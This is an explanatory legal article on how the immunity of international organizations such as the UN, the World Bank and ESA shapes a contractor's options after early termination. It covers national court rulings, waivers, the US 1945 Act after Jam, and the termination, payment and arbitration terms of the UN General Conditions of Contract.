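# Immunity and arbitration when an international organization terminates a contractor

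## International organizations, their immunity and their contractors

International organizations such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the European Space Agency (ESA) buy construction work, equipment, fuel, research and much else from contractors. If an organization ends a contract early and the contractor objects, the two sides have an ordinary commercial dispute, except that the organization has immunity in most national courts, so a judge cannot hear the claim. The contractor has to seek its money another way, usually through negotiation and then arbitration, a private hearing before arbitrators whose decision (the award) binds both sides.

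A company that delivers fuel to a UN peacekeeping mission might receive a termination notice that it thinks breaches the contract, while some of its invoices are still unpaid. It could sue a commercial customer wherever that customer has its office, but a national court would normally dismiss a case against the UN at the outset, without considering the merits. Such a dispute is fairly typical. According to the UN's own account of its arbitrations, reproduced in Reinisch (2025), *Third report on the settlement of disputes*, the claims generally come from vendors to peace operations and concern supplies and services such as fuel, food rations, air charter and building work, with termination one of the main issues.

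August Reinisch wrote that report for the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. The Commission adopted draft guidelines on such disputes on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). The guidelines will not bind anyone, so for a contractor the binding rules are still those in the treaties and its own contract.

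### What an international organization is

Under the International Law Commission's working definition, which Gulati quotes in *The International Law Commission's Work*, an international organization has its own legal personality under international law, is created by a treaty or another instrument of international law, and has at least one organ that can express a will distinct from that of its members. Its members may include entities other than states. Multinational companies and non-governmental organizations do not meet the definition. The distinct will matters to a contractor because its counterparty is the organization itself, not the governments behind it.

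Personality under international law lets an organization deal with states, but to rent an office or order a satellite part, it also needs to be a legal person in national law, as a company is. Treaties usually grant this status in a single line. Section 1 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) gives the UN the capacity to contract, to own and sell property, and to bring legal proceedings. The resulting contracts are mostly private-law contracts. Many name a national law to govern them, but the UN's standard contract is instead governed by its own terms and general principles of commercial law.

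An international organization has a harder time being recognized as a legal person in a state that is not bound by its treaty. The Arab Monetary Fund sued in England, which was not a party to the Fund's treaty, to recover money that its former director general had allegedly embezzled. As Reinisch recounts, the Fund had to go through three levels of court before the House of Lords accepted that it existed as a legal person, on the ground that its host state's law had made it one.

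### Why states gave organizations immunity

The League of Nations' founding Covenant protected the League's officials and property, but did not protect the League itself from lawsuits. Switzerland, the host state, agreed only in 1926 that its courts could not hear a case against the League without the League's consent. The UN Charter then set the pattern for most later treaties by giving the organization the immunities necessary for its purposes.

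Two reasons for immunity usually appear in the case law. An organization needs to work without interference from national authorities, and immunity protects the balance among its members. The UN made the second argument in a 1980 brief to a US appeals court. It said that a treaty fixes how much influence each member has, and that a member should not gain more just because the organization's headquarters or bank account is on its territory. It described immunity as the members' "reciprocal pledge" not to seek such an advantage.

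This argument is strong when a claimant wants a court to change what an organization does. A host-state judge who could order an agency to keep a particular supplier would be directing how it spends a budget to which all the members contribute. The argument is much weaker when a supplier only wants its invoices paid. Reinisch concedes that national courts may be very well placed to decide contract claims under their own law, and that doing so may not always hamper an organization's independence. He still recommends that courts respect immunity as a matter of principle, provided that private parties have another way to get an independent decision.

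Immunity can come from the organization's founding treaty, a general treaty on privileges, a headquarters agreement with the host state, or a national statute. Lawyers still dispute whether it also exists as unwritten customary law. A contractor therefore has to find out which instrument binds the state where it wants to sue. In the United States, for instance, a 1945 statute gives organizations the same immunity as foreign governments. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), that no longer means absolute immunity.

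### Suing, seizing and searching

The word "immunity" often covers several protections. An organization can lack one and keep the others, so it is better for a contractor to consider them separately.

Immunity from jurisdiction stops a court from hearing the case. Immunity from execution stops a court from seizing the organization's assets to satisfy a judgment or an award. A contractor could therefore win and still have no way to collect if the organization refuses to pay. The UN has both immunities, because the phrase "every form of legal process" in its Convention has long been read broadly to cover enforcement as well as trial.

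Inviolability is a separate protection that keeps national authorities out of the organization's premises and away from its files. Under sections 3 and 4 of the United Nations Convention, nobody may search or requisition UN property, and the UN's archives and all documents it holds are inviolable wherever they are. A terminated contractor therefore cannot send a bailiff to fetch equipment it left on UN premises, and no national court can compel the UN to produce an internal memo containing the reasons for the termination.

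An organization that outsiders can sue may still be able to refuse to disclose its files. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the original part of the World Bank, has separate sections on judicial process, seizure of assets and archives in its *IBRD Articles of Agreement* (2012). In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the World Bank Group had not given up the protection of its archives by voluntarily handing over some documents.

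### Waiver

A waiver is an organization's consent to give up an immunity. Most treaties require it to be express, so neither silence nor ordinary conduct in a lawsuit is enough. When a builder sued the OPEC Fund for International Development in Austria, the Austrian Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Fund had not waived any immunity by accepting delivery of the court papers.

A contractor would prefer to have a waiver of immunity in the contract itself, before any dispute arises. Whether an organization can give one depends on its treaty. The International Monetary Fund's articles allow it to waive immunity in a contract. The UN may waive immunity only "in any particular case", and its lawyers concluded in 1976 that this rules out a promise in advance, because the drafters had deliberately narrowed the wording. Reinisch reports that this reading is generally accepted, though some doubts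 remain. Some courts have been less strict about advance waivers by other organizations. The African Reinsurance Corporation signed a building contract that named the Lagos High Court as the forum for disputes, then claimed immunity when the builder sued there. In 2007 Nigeria's Supreme Court treated the clause as a waiver and called the corporation's position "very ridiculous and unethical".

A contractor cannot rely on an organization to waive its immunity after a dispute has begun. The UN Office for Project Services, which runs projects and procurement for other bodies, told the Commission that it has no practice of waiving immunity, even when the parties have no other way to settle a dispute. When sued, the UN usually does not appear in court but asks the host government's foreign ministry to assert immunity on its behalf.

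### The main treaty models

**Immunity from every form of legal process.** Section 2 of the United Nations Convention is the model for this group. It gives the UN and its assets "immunity from every form of legal process" except where the UN "has expressly waived its immunity". Even then, "no waiver of immunity shall extend to any measure of execution". Under that wording, the UN could agree to a lawsuit and lose, and the winner still couldn't seize its bank accounts. The UN's specialized agencies, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States have clauses with the same core phrase.

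Development banks borrow on capital markets, and their founding treaties generally say where people may sue them. The World Bank's clause, which Reinisch prints in full, allows actions "only in a court of competent jurisdiction" in a member state where the bank has an office, has appointed an agent to receive court papers, or has issued or guaranteed securities. The bank's assets are immune from seizure only until final judgment, so a contractor who wins can then seek to seize them. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private-sector lending, has the same arrangement. Its text, published by the Dutch government's law portal Overheid.nl (1965), replaces the immunity clause that normally applies to the UN's specialized agencies. In the United States, under the US Code's *Jurisdiction and venue of actions* (2020), the World Bank counts as an inhabitant of the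 federal district where it has its main US office, whether it sues or is sued.

The World Bank clause does, however, bar suits by member states and by anyone "acting for or deriving claims from members". This is not a problem for a private builder, but a contractor that belongs to a member government might have to show that the claim is its own. Some other development banks are much closer to the UN model. *Immunity from Judicial Proceedings* (1992) reproduces the Asian Development Bank's Article 50, which makes the bank immune from every form of legal process except in cases connected with its borrowing, its guarantees or its dealings in securities. A bondholder can therefore sue, but a company that lost its contract halfway through building the bank's offices probably cannot, because its claim is unrelated to any of those activities.

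**Compulsory arbitration with enforceable awards.** ESA, which places research and industrial contracts across Europe, has a third arrangement. Article IV of its *Convention-Annex I* gives the agency immunity from jurisdiction and execution, except "in respect of an enforcement of an arbitration award" made under Article XXV. Article XXV requires the agency to "provide for arbitration" in every written contract outside its staff rules. The arbitration clause must name the governing law and the country where the arbitrators sit, and that country's procedure applies. The contractor cannot get a trial in a national court, but if it wins the arbitration, it can enforce the award under the ordinary rules of the state where it finds ESA assets.

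ESA's property is still immune from provisional court measures, so a contractor cannot freeze the agency's funds while the arbitration is running. Article IV requires ESA's Council, where the member states sit, to waive immunity whenever relying on it would "impede the course of justice" and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. This duty may be less generous than it sounds, because the Council itself decides whether to waive immunity.

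The ESA model looks considerably better for a terminated contractor than the UN one, more because of its enforcement exception than because of its duty to arbitrate. The Council of Europe's treaty shows why the exception matters. It explicitly requires arbitration of disputes with private suppliers but also grants immunity from every form of legal process, so a supplier has a right to an award but must rely on the organization to pay it voluntarily.

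### The duty to offer another way

The UN has immunity, but under section 29 of the United Nations Convention it "shall make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes and other private-law disputes to which it is a party. The specialized agencies have a parallel duty. These duties are why UN contracts contain arbitration clauses, although section 29 does not mention arbitration or define "appropriate".

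A contractor's claim for payment falls expressly within section 29, but the limits of the duty are less clear. The UN regards claims about how it exercises its constitutional functions as public and therefore outside the section. In 2013 it refused on similar grounds to receive the claims of cholera victims in Haiti, because reviewing them would involve "political and policy matters". Critics thought this stretched the exclusion much too far. Reinisch suggests a more workable test, under which a claim that aims to stop an organ from carrying out its functions is not a private-law claim, while a claim for compensation may well be. On that test, section 29 should cover a contractor who seeks money after a mission closes, but a contractor who seeks an order to keep the mission's contract in force has a weaker case.

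Most courts have held that the UN keeps its immunity even when it offers no appropriate mode of settlement. In the Haiti litigation, a federal court in New York found nothing in the Convention that makes section 2 conditional on section 29, and the appeals court agreed in 2016. A Brussels court had reached much the same result in 1969, dismissing a case even though it acknowledged that the claimant had no court to go to and called this regrettable. By contrast, Argentina's Supreme Court struck down a different organization's immunity because it left the claimant with no forum. In Europe the argument has mostly moved from treaty duties to human rights, since *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) made the availability of "reasonable alternative means" a central question.

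The contractor also cannot enforce section 29 on its own. The UN owes this duty under a treaty with states, and under section 30, disagreements between the UN and a member go to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both must accept. The contractor would have to persuade its government to take up the matter, and governments seldom do this against international organizations.

### The organization as claimant

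Immunity does not stop the organization from suing the contractor. The treaties that protect it from lawsuits also give it the capacity to start them, and courts have rarely objected. In 1950 the UN won damages in a US court for cargo lost and damaged at sea. In 1952 it sued a shipping company in Montreal for money owed, and the judge rejected the company's argument that the Secretary-General had no authority under Canadian corporate law to represent the UN.

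In *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his fellow members of the Commission that immunity prevents private parties from suing organizations in the courts best placed to apply the relevant law, while organizations can still bring claims there. He added that arbitration is so costly and complex that it is realistic only for high-profile disputes. That seems right for a consultant owed a small fee, but the cost and complexity seem less of a problem for a large industrial contractor.

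In practice, organizations seldom sue private parties, so the imbalance affects bargaining more than litigation. An arbitration clause also reduces it. The International Civil Aviation Organization once asked a Canadian court to block an arbitration begun by a contractual partner, Tripal Systems. The court accepted the organization's standing to sue but refused to stop the arbitration.

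## How national courts decide whether immunity covers a contract dispute

When a contractor sues an international organization, the judge has to decide whether immunity applies before considering the contract. The judge usually identifies the instrument that grants immunity in that country, determines how far the immunity extends, looks for an exception that covers the claim, and considers whether the organization has waived its immunity. Some courts also ask whether the contractor has anywhere else to take the dispute, an argument that comes from human rights law.

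Courts in different countries reach very different results. To compare them, suppose an organization ends a five-year contract with a company that runs its computer network, and the company sues for money it says the organization still owes.

### Which instrument applies

A treaty binds a state only on the terms the state accepted. Italy joined the convention on the UN's specialized agencies with a reservation that the agencies would have only the same limited immunity as foreign states. Italian courts later heard rent disputes between the Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency in Rome, and its landlord. The reservation caused a major dispute between Italy and the agency, and Reinisch calls its legality controversial.

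A headquarters agreement may not give an organization immunity outside its host state. In 1987 a Malaysian court held that the International Tin Council's agreement with the United Kingdom gave it immunity only in that country. The Council had made a commercial deal with a Malaysian company, so it had to answer the claim in Malaysia.

The instrument must also have effect in domestic law. The Netherlands hosts about 40 international organizations. They can rely directly on a treaty in Dutch courts if the government has published it and its wording is "self-executing", meaning that a court can apply it without further legislation (Henquet 2022, *The third-party liability of international organisations*). Other countries need a statute first, which may define the immunity differently from the treaty.

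### Absolute, functional and restrictive readings

Courts that read immunity as absolute dismiss any claim, whatever its subject, unless the organization has consented to it. Courts usually read "immunity from every form of legal process" this way. The network company's claim would be dismissed at the outset, even if the organization admitted that it had not paid. Henquet identified nine cases in which the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on an organization's immunity, and the court upheld the immunity in all nine.

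Henquet defends this approach by arguing that a judgment can cause trouble for the organization even when nobody can enforce it against the organization's assets. The winner might deduct the sum from money it owes the organization, or member states might press the organization to pay. But a contractor who deducts an unpaid judgment in this way hardly interferes with the organization's mission.

Under a functional reading, immunity covers only acts an organization performs as part of its official functions, so the outcome depends largely on how broadly the judge defines those functions. In 2004 Russia's Supreme Commercial Court held that MIR, an intergovernmental broadcaster, had no immunity for buying equipment or shares, because such purchases went beyond its broadcasting purposes. In 2005, however, a Kenyan court upheld an insect research centre's immunity in an employment case because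 the contract fell "squarely within the operations" of the centre.

The network company could probably sue under the Russian approach, because running computers is not what the organization was set up to do, but probably not under the Kenyan approach, because the organization needs the network to operate. Oddly, the Kenyan approach makes a contractor less able to sue the more important its work is to the organization.

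Courts that read immunity restrictively borrow a distinction from the law on foreign states, which are immune for sovereign acts but not for commercial ones. Kenya's Court of Appeal used it in 1999 to let a steel company sue a regional development bank over a loan. Nigeria's Supreme Court also relied on it, among other reasons, to hear the builder's claim against the African Reinsurance Corporation, since a building contract is commercial. The network company would have its best chance in these courts, because any business can buy computer services and cancel the order.

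A supplier can lose even under the restrictive reading of immunity if the judge looks at the purpose of a purchase instead of its nature, because almost any purchase by an international organization serves its public purpose. A company selling laboratory systems had a dispute with an agronomic institute in Crete over a proposed supply contract. Greece's Council of State held in 2007 that the institute was immune, because the contract served its public purpose of training people who work in agriculture.

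Italy's highest court let an interpreter sue an international institute in 1977, reasoning that she mechanically repeated other people's words and took no part in its decisions. A Dutch court reached the opposite result in 1984 in a claim over translating and interpreting at the Iran–US Claims Tribunal, reasoning that the tribunal could not do its job without these services. Whether a court focuses on the worker's tasks or the organization's needs probably matters more to a contractor than whether it calls its test functional or restrictive.

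### The 1945 Act in the United States

In the United States, the result depends heavily on which treaty or statute applies. The UN has absolute immunity under the United Nations Convention, which the US ratified in 1970. The US never ratified the separate convention on the specialized agencies, so their immunity, like that of many other organizations, comes mainly from the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945.

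The Act protects an organization only if the President designates it by executive order, and the US generally has to be a participant in the organization. President Truman designated the UN in 1946, and President Johnson designated ESA's predecessor in 1966. By 2010, eighty organizations were on the list.

The President may also withhold, withdraw, condition or limit an organization's privileges in light of its functions. The orders designating INTERPOL, the police organization, and INTELSAT, then an intergovernmental satellite operator, each withheld some privileges. A contractor therefore needs to read the organization's executive order as well as the Act.

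Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, designated organizations have the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, unless they expressly waive it for a proceeding or in a contract. When Congress passed the Act, foreign governments had almost complete immunity. The State Department abandoned that policy in 1952 because governments were doing more business and it thought their trading partners should be able to go to court. Congress put the narrower rule into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 but did not amend the 1945 Act, so lawyers disagreed about whether "same immunity" meant the immunity foreign governments had in 1945 or the immunity they have today.

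In *Atkinson v. Inter-American Development Bank* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that the International Organizations Immunities Act gave organizations the immunity foreign governments had in 1945, when the law was passed. A woman had tried to collect court judgments from her former husband's wages at the bank. The judges reasoned that Congress had left it to the President, not the courts, to update each organization's immunity. The ruling mattered a great deal in practice because many organizations have their headquarters in Washington.

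The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on a supplier's claim in *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2010). OSS Nokalva, a New Jersey software company, had signed four sets of licence and maintenance agreements with ESA between 1996 and 2004. It alleged that ESA had passed its software to third parties without permission and had not paid for some of it. ESA claimed absolute immunity under the 1945 Act.

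The appeals court held that a law referring to a general body of rules normally includes later changes to those rules. It also noted that Germany, acting alone, could not have claimed immunity for the same contracts. The judges saw no reason to protect a group of states more than each of its members, and thought such protection might encourage governments to avoid their obligations by acting through organizations. No one disputed that ESA's purchases were commercial, so the lawsuit could continue.

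OSS Nokalva had not yet proved that ESA owed it anything, and the case was not about termination. But the reasoning should apply equally to the network company, because cancelling a commercial contract is as much a commercial act as signing one.

### *Jam* and the cases since

In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the disagreement in favour of the immunity that foreign governments have today. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington, saying the plant had polluted their land, air and water. The lower courts dismissed the case under *Atkinson*.

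Seven justices voted to reverse. They compared the words "same immunity" with a civil rights law of 1866, which gives all citizens the "same right" to make contracts as white citizens and means equality at any given time. They also rejected the argument from the President's powers, because the President can adjust the rules for one organization at a time even if the general rules change.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the words could support either reading and looked instead at what Congress was trying to do in 1945, when the US had just promised broad immunity to several new organizations. The IFC also argued that development banks carry out their public mission by lending money, so an exception for commerce might expose nearly everything they do to lawsuits. The majority called this fear "inflated", because some loans may not count as commercial and the 1976 Act sets further conditions.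 That debate matters less to a supplier, whose contract is likely to count as commercial even if the bank's loans do not.

Later decisions suggest that *Jam* only partly opened US courts to claims against international organizations. The Indian claimants in *Jam* lost in 2021, when the D.C. Circuit held that their case was essentially about conduct in India. In *Rodríguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022), Cuban doctors alleged that the organization had helped to run a forced labour scheme in Brazil. The same court allowed their claim that the organization had moved money for the scheme through the US for a fee. Also in 2022, a federal appeals court in New York upheld INTERPOL's immunity from a man's claim for damages over a notice it had circulated about him. None of these claimants was a supplier with a terminated contract, so *OSS Nokalva* is still the closest precedent.

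### The commercial-activity and arbitration exceptions

The 1976 Act grants immunity, with exceptions. The commercial activity exception covers claims based on business that the defendant carries on in the United States, on an act in the United States connected with business elsewhere, or on an act abroad that is connected with business abroad and has a direct effect in the United States. An activity is commercial if it is the type of thing private parties do in trade. This test depends on the nature of the act, so a US court should not grant immunity for a purchase because its purpose is worthy, as the Greek court did.

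If the network company worked at the organization's Washington office, its claim would easily fit the commercial activity exception to immunity. If it worked in Paris and received its termination notice there, it would need to show that the termination had a direct effect in the United States. A requirement that the company be paid in the United States might be enough, since the US Supreme Court found a direct effect in 1992 when Argentina postponed bond payments due in New York. A French company with a French bank account would probably have no case in US courts, even if its contract was clearly commercial.

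The claim must also be based on the commercial activity itself or on an act connected with it. The Indian villagers lost on this point because the harm they complained of happened at the plant. A terminated contractor should have less difficulty, since it is complaining about the termination and the refusal to pay.

The 1976 Act also makes an exception for arbitration. A US court may enforce a foreign state's agreement to arbitrate with a private party, or confirm the resulting award, if the arbitration takes place in the United States or a treaty on enforcing awards covers it. Under *Jam*, the same rule should apply to an organization whose only immunity comes from the 1945 Act. The network company could then ask the court to order arbitration even if it had done all its work abroad.

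### Why the UN is still immune, and the UNRWA cases

*Jam* did not change the UN's immunity, because the 1945 Act sets only default rules. The U.S. Supreme Court said that an organization's charter can specify a different level of immunity, and cited the treaties of the UN and the International Monetary Fund as examples. U.S. courts apply the United Nations Convention directly, and it has no exception for commerce. The network company could therefore sue a development bank that relies on the Act, but it could not sue the UN over an identical contract.

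Leonard A. Sacks & Associates, a contractor, won an arbitration award against the International Monetary Fund and then asked a court to modify or cancel it. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit refused because the Fund's treaty gave it absolute immunity, which the Fund had explicitly reaffirmed in the arbitration agreement.

The US has sometimes asked for something in return for full immunity. When the Organization of American States received it, the organization promised to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes that a claimant could have taken to court against a foreign government. Its contractors lost access to US courts but should have another way to resolve a commercial claim.

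The US government recently changed its view of who counts as the UN. Victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and their families have sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, accusing it of aiding Hamas. In 2024 the Biden administration told a New York court that UNRWA was immune. According to the law firm Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025), the US government had consistently supported the UN's immunity in court up to that point. In April 2025 the Trump administration reversed the government's position on UNRWA.

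Judge Analisa Torres rejected the new position and dismissed the New York case later that year. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*, Torres found that the treaty unambiguously covers UNRWA as a "subsidiary organ" of the UN, and gave little weight to either administration's statement. She did not rule on the 1945 Act.

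The government tried again on 3 April 2026 with a statement to a Washington court in a second case. The United States (2026) argued that a subsidiary organ can perform only functions that its parent has. The General Assembly, which created UNRWA, mostly discusses, recommends and approves budgets, while UNRWA has more than 30,000 employees and provides schooling and health care to millions of people. On this view, UNRWA cannot be a subsidiary organ. No President has separately designated it under the 1945 Act either.

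Some history supported the government's position. In the 1949 resolution creating UNRWA, the General Assembly asked governments to grant the agency immunity, which would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered it. But the Assembly has also repeatedly called UNRWA a subsidiary organ, and a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog described the New York case as easy.

The government's argument about functions may also be too broad, because it could extend to other bodies the General Assembly has created that run aid programmes and buy supplies for them. The United States insisted that its analysis applies only to UNRWA, which it called unique, but a court that accepted the argument might find it hard to limit it to that agency. Suppliers to peacekeeping missions would have less to gain, since the Security Council, which sets up most missions, has wider powers than the Assembly.

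An appeal in the New York case was pending when the government filed its statement. In a third case, in Delaware, the plaintiffs had filed *Plaintiffs’ Answering Brief in Opposition to Defendant UNRWA’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026) in January. For now, US courts will probably still treat the UN and its subsidiary organs as absolutely immune, but they can no longer assume the US government will support them.

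### Waiver and the *Mendaro* test

A contract clause naming a court is the most promising evidence of a waiver. French courts treated such a clause as a waiver in an employment case in the 1980s. The English High Court did the same in a 1986 case against the International Tin Council, although the Council's headquarters agreement required a waiver "in a particular case". A clause that only chooses the governing law is much weaker evidence. Alaska's Supreme Court explained in 2012 that such a clause guides how a judge interprets the contract if there is a lawsuit, but is not consent to one.

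US courts have also found waivers in founding treaties. In 1967 the D.C. Circuit read the clause on lawsuits in the Inter-American Development Bank's treaty as a broad waiver of the bank's immunity under the 1945 Act. This let a borrower sue, though its claim failed on other grounds. The same reading would also have let development banks' employees sue.

The D.C. Circuit avoided this result in *Mendaro v. World Bank* (1983), in which a former employee alleged sexual harassment and discrimination. It held that a general waiver covers a type of lawsuit only if the organization gets a "corresponding benefit" from allowing it. Companies may refuse to lend or sell to a bank they cannot sue, so the bank benefits from letting them sue. The court saw no similar benefit in employment lawsuits and dismissed the case. A later decision, *Osseiran v. International Finance Corporation* (2009), let a prospective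 investor sue because the claim came from the IFC's dealings with the outside world. The network company should pass this test for the same reason.

Reinisch objects that the banks' clauses are not really waivers, because most of these treaties never granted broad immunity from lawsuits. On this view, US courts invented a waiver that was too wide and then had to invent a way to narrow it. Judge Pillard of the D.C. Circuit thought *Atkinson* had taken "a wrong turn" and considered *Mendaro* wrongly decided too. The *Mendaro* test did at least keep the banks' internal staffing disputes out of national courts.

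*OSS Nokalva* showed the weakness of the waiver test in contract disputes. The trial judge had found that ESA waived its immunity, partly because suppliers would hesitate to deal with an organization that treated them unfairly. The Third Circuit observed that this is true of all commercial transactions. If so, the test adds little to the commercial-activity exception, at least for an ordinary supplier. The trial judge had also overlooked that ESA's Council decides whether to waive immunity.

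The company had a more direct argument because the parties had expressly accepted the jurisdiction of the New Jersey courts in their later agreements. In the first agreement, they had crossed out a similar clause and chosen arbitration in Princeton. ESA said that leaving the clause in the later agreements was a mistake. The Third Circuit did not need to decide whether that mattered because it had already found that ESA was not immune.

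## What the contract says about termination and disputes

If no court will hear the network company's claim, what it can recover depends mostly on the contract it signed. According to the United Nations, its Procurement Division attaches standard General Conditions to its contracts, and these form part of the contract. The UN has separate versions for goods, services, goods and services together, and small contracts in the field.

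A supplier may accept these terms before it has a contract. In August 2026 UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for towns and cities, asked companies for prices to drill a well in Quetta, Pakistan. Under its *Request for Quotation 3200038731* (2026), every company that submitted a price also confirmed that it had read and accepted the General Conditions.

The United Nations' *General Conditions of Contract* (2012) includes a version for services dated April 2012. In *Revisions to the United Nations General Conditions of Contract*, a memo from the UN's legal office, Pozenel (2012) described that year's changes as technical and dated the last thorough revision to 2008. The office has since said it is revising the dispute clauses, according to the International Law Commission's *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2024), which collects replies from governments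 and organizations. The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) already lists separate conditions for contracts signed before September 2024.

The 2012 text still seems to be in use elsewhere. UNSSC's *Website design and development* (2025), a tender from the UN System Staff College in Turin, cites the same article numbers for termination, disputes and immunity. A contractor should still check which version its own contract includes.

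### Grounds and notice periods

Suppose the network company's customer is the UN. Under the 2012 services conditions, the contract can end early in six ways.

| Reason | Who may end the contract | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cause, which the conditions do not define | Either side | 30 days |
| No reason | The UN | 60 days |
| A cut in the UN's relevant mandate or funding | The UN | Written notice, with no minimum period |
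| War, natural disaster or a similar event that stops the contractor from performing | The UN | 7 days |
| The contractor's insolvency or serious financial decline | The UN | None |
| Breach of an "essential term" | The UN | Immediate on notice |

The contractor can leave only for cause, so it has to keep working even if the contract becomes unprofitable. It also has no general right to correct a failure before the UN ends the contract. Under the UNSSC form, which is a little more detailed, the college may either ask the contractor to redo poor work within thirty days or hire someone else at the contractor's expense. If the college decides that the failure cannot be corrected, it may terminate for cause or use the sixty-day right, which requires no reason. An organization that doubts it can prove bad performance can therefore avoid having to do so by waiting another month.

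The funding clause is understandable, because the UN spends money that its members grant it and can hardly keep paying for a mission that the Security Council has closed. But the clause also covers partial cuts, and the UN does not have to show that a cut made the contract unaffordable. If the clause is read literally, the UN could end the network contract after a modest cut to the relevant budget, without even giving the sixty days' notice.

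The clause on financial decline could be harsh for a contractor that depends heavily on the UN. It lets the UN terminate the contract immediately if the UN reasonably determines that the contractor's finances have worsened enough to threaten its work. A company whose finances worsened because the UN had not paid its invoices could therefore lose the contract and also have to compensate the UN for the costs of the termination.

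A breach of any essential term allows the UN to end all its contracts with the company "without any liability for termination charges". Most of these terms concern serious misconduct, such as bribery, child labour and sexual exploitation, but two concern ordinary operations. Article 23 forbids the contractor to accept instructions about its work from any authority outside the UN, and Article 25 requires it to obey all laws that bear on the work.

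These duties can conflict. If a national regulator ordered the network company to preserve certain traffic records, the company might breach Article 23 by obeying or Article 25 by refusing. It must promptly tell the UN about any such order, which gives the two sides a chance to find a solution. Arbitrators would probably also distinguish a general legal duty from an attempt to direct the UN's work. However, the text does not make that distinction, and the penalty for getting it wrong is severe.

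The UN may not need to terminate a contract to stop using a contractor. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the UN does not have to buy a minimum quantity, and it can buy the same service from another supplier at any time. Under the UNSSC form, the college buys work through separate task orders and can cancel one without charge up to 48 hours before the work is due. A contractor could therefore keep its contract for the full term and receive almost no orders.

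### What the contractor hands over

As soon as it receives the notice, the contractor must start closing down the work, keep its expenses to a minimum, make no new commitments and cancel the related subcontracts, unless the UN directs otherwise. The UN would presumably tell the network company to keep the system running until a replacement was ready, but the company cannot insist on working through the sixty-day notice period.

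The contractor must also transfer to the UN ownership of finished and unfinished work, supplies and other material that it produced or acquired for the terminated part of the contract. It must hand over plans, drawings and information, even if they are incomplete, and return any equipment the UN supplied in the condition in which it arrived, apart from normal wear.

No provision in the United Nations conditions lets the contractor withhold these things until it is paid. Article 7 also forbids the contractor from registering a lien (a claim over property as security for a debt) against goods it has supplied. The contractor therefore loses most of its practical leverage soon after the termination notice arrives.

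Intellectual property usually follows the same pattern. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the UN owns whatever the contractor developed for it under the contract. The contractor keeps the tools it already had or developed independently, but grants the UN a perpetual licence to use them for the contract's purposes. If the network company had installed its own monitoring software, the UN could argue that a perpetual licence must outlast termination. The company could reply that the licence covers only the purposes of its own contract, so the UN cannot give the software to a competitor that takes over the work. The wording supports both arguments, and OSS Nokalva's complaint that ESA had passed its software to third parties suggests that the problem arises in practice.

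### What the UN pays

After any termination, the UN pays only for goods and services that the contractor delivered in accordance with the contract and that the UN ordered or received before the termination notice. The conditions provide no separate payment for lost profit, redundancy costs, cancelled subcontracts or investments that the contractor expected to recover over the full term.

Suppose the network contract is worth $12 million over five years, or $200,000 a month, and the company spent $1.5 million on equipment at the start. After eighteen months the UN gives sixty days' notice without a reason and asks the company to keep working until the end of the notice period. The company earns about $4 million for twenty months of service and loses the other $8 million in revenue. If it had spread the equipment cost evenly over the five years, it also has not recovered $1 million of that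 cost. The UN might claim the equipment as material that the company acquired for the contract. The company would then have a good argument that it had delivered goods the UN should pay for.

The same payment rule applies if the UN terminates for cause, which makes it hard to calculate damages for a wrongful termination. If arbitrators found that the network company had done nothing wrong, the company would ask for its profits over the remaining term. The UN could reply that it was free to end the contract on sixty days' notice, so the company lost at most thirty days' work because of the mistake. That reply seems strong, although arbitrators might hold the UN to the reason it gave, or decide that the payment limit applies only to terminations that comply with the contract.

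The stated reason for termination still matters because a contractor in breach may owe the UN money. The UNSSC form allows the college to deduct a debt under one contract from a payment due under another, without prior notice. The college may also withhold payment if, in its opinion, the contractor has not performed properly, but it must pay any part of an invoice that it does not dispute.

The contractor is usually owed money when such a dispute begins. UN-Habitat discourages advance payment and normally pays thirty days after satisfactory delivery and an invoice, so the contractor has almost always done some work it has not yet been paid for. For three years after termination, the UN may also audit the invoices it has paid and demand refunds.

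### Starting a dispute does not suspend the termination

Under Article 13.1, starting conciliation or arbitration is not a cause for either side to terminate the contract, and does not itself end it. The UN therefore cannot dismiss a contractor simply for bringing a claim. But no clause delays a termination while the parties dispute it.

The notice periods make this worse for the contractor. Neither side can begin arbitration until sixty days after one of them asks in writing for an amicable settlement. If the network company received a thirty-day notice on 1 March and asked for a settlement the same day, its contract would end on 31 March, but it could not begin arbitration until about 30 April. Appointing arbitrators would take more time, and by then another company might well be running the network.

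Once appointed, the arbitrators may order protective measures for goods, services, property or confidential information. The company could argue that this power lets them order the UN to keep it working temporarily. The clause expressly lets arbitrators terminate the contract but does not mention restoring it. Even if the company won such an order, it would gain little, because the UN could terminate the contract again with a new sixty-day notice.

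### From negotiation to arbitration

Article 16 first requires both sides to use their "best efforts" to settle the dispute. If both sides agree, they may try conciliation, in which a neutral person helps them reach their own agreement, under rules from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Parties have rarely used conciliation, according to a reply from the UN's legal office that the International Law Commission published.

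If the dispute is not settled within sixty days, either side may refer it to arbitration under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules. These procedural rules don't require an arbitration institution to run the case. Article 16 covers disputes about the contract's "breach, termination, or invalidity", so the UN cannot avoid arbitration by arguing that the contract has ended. Both sides agree to accept the award as final.

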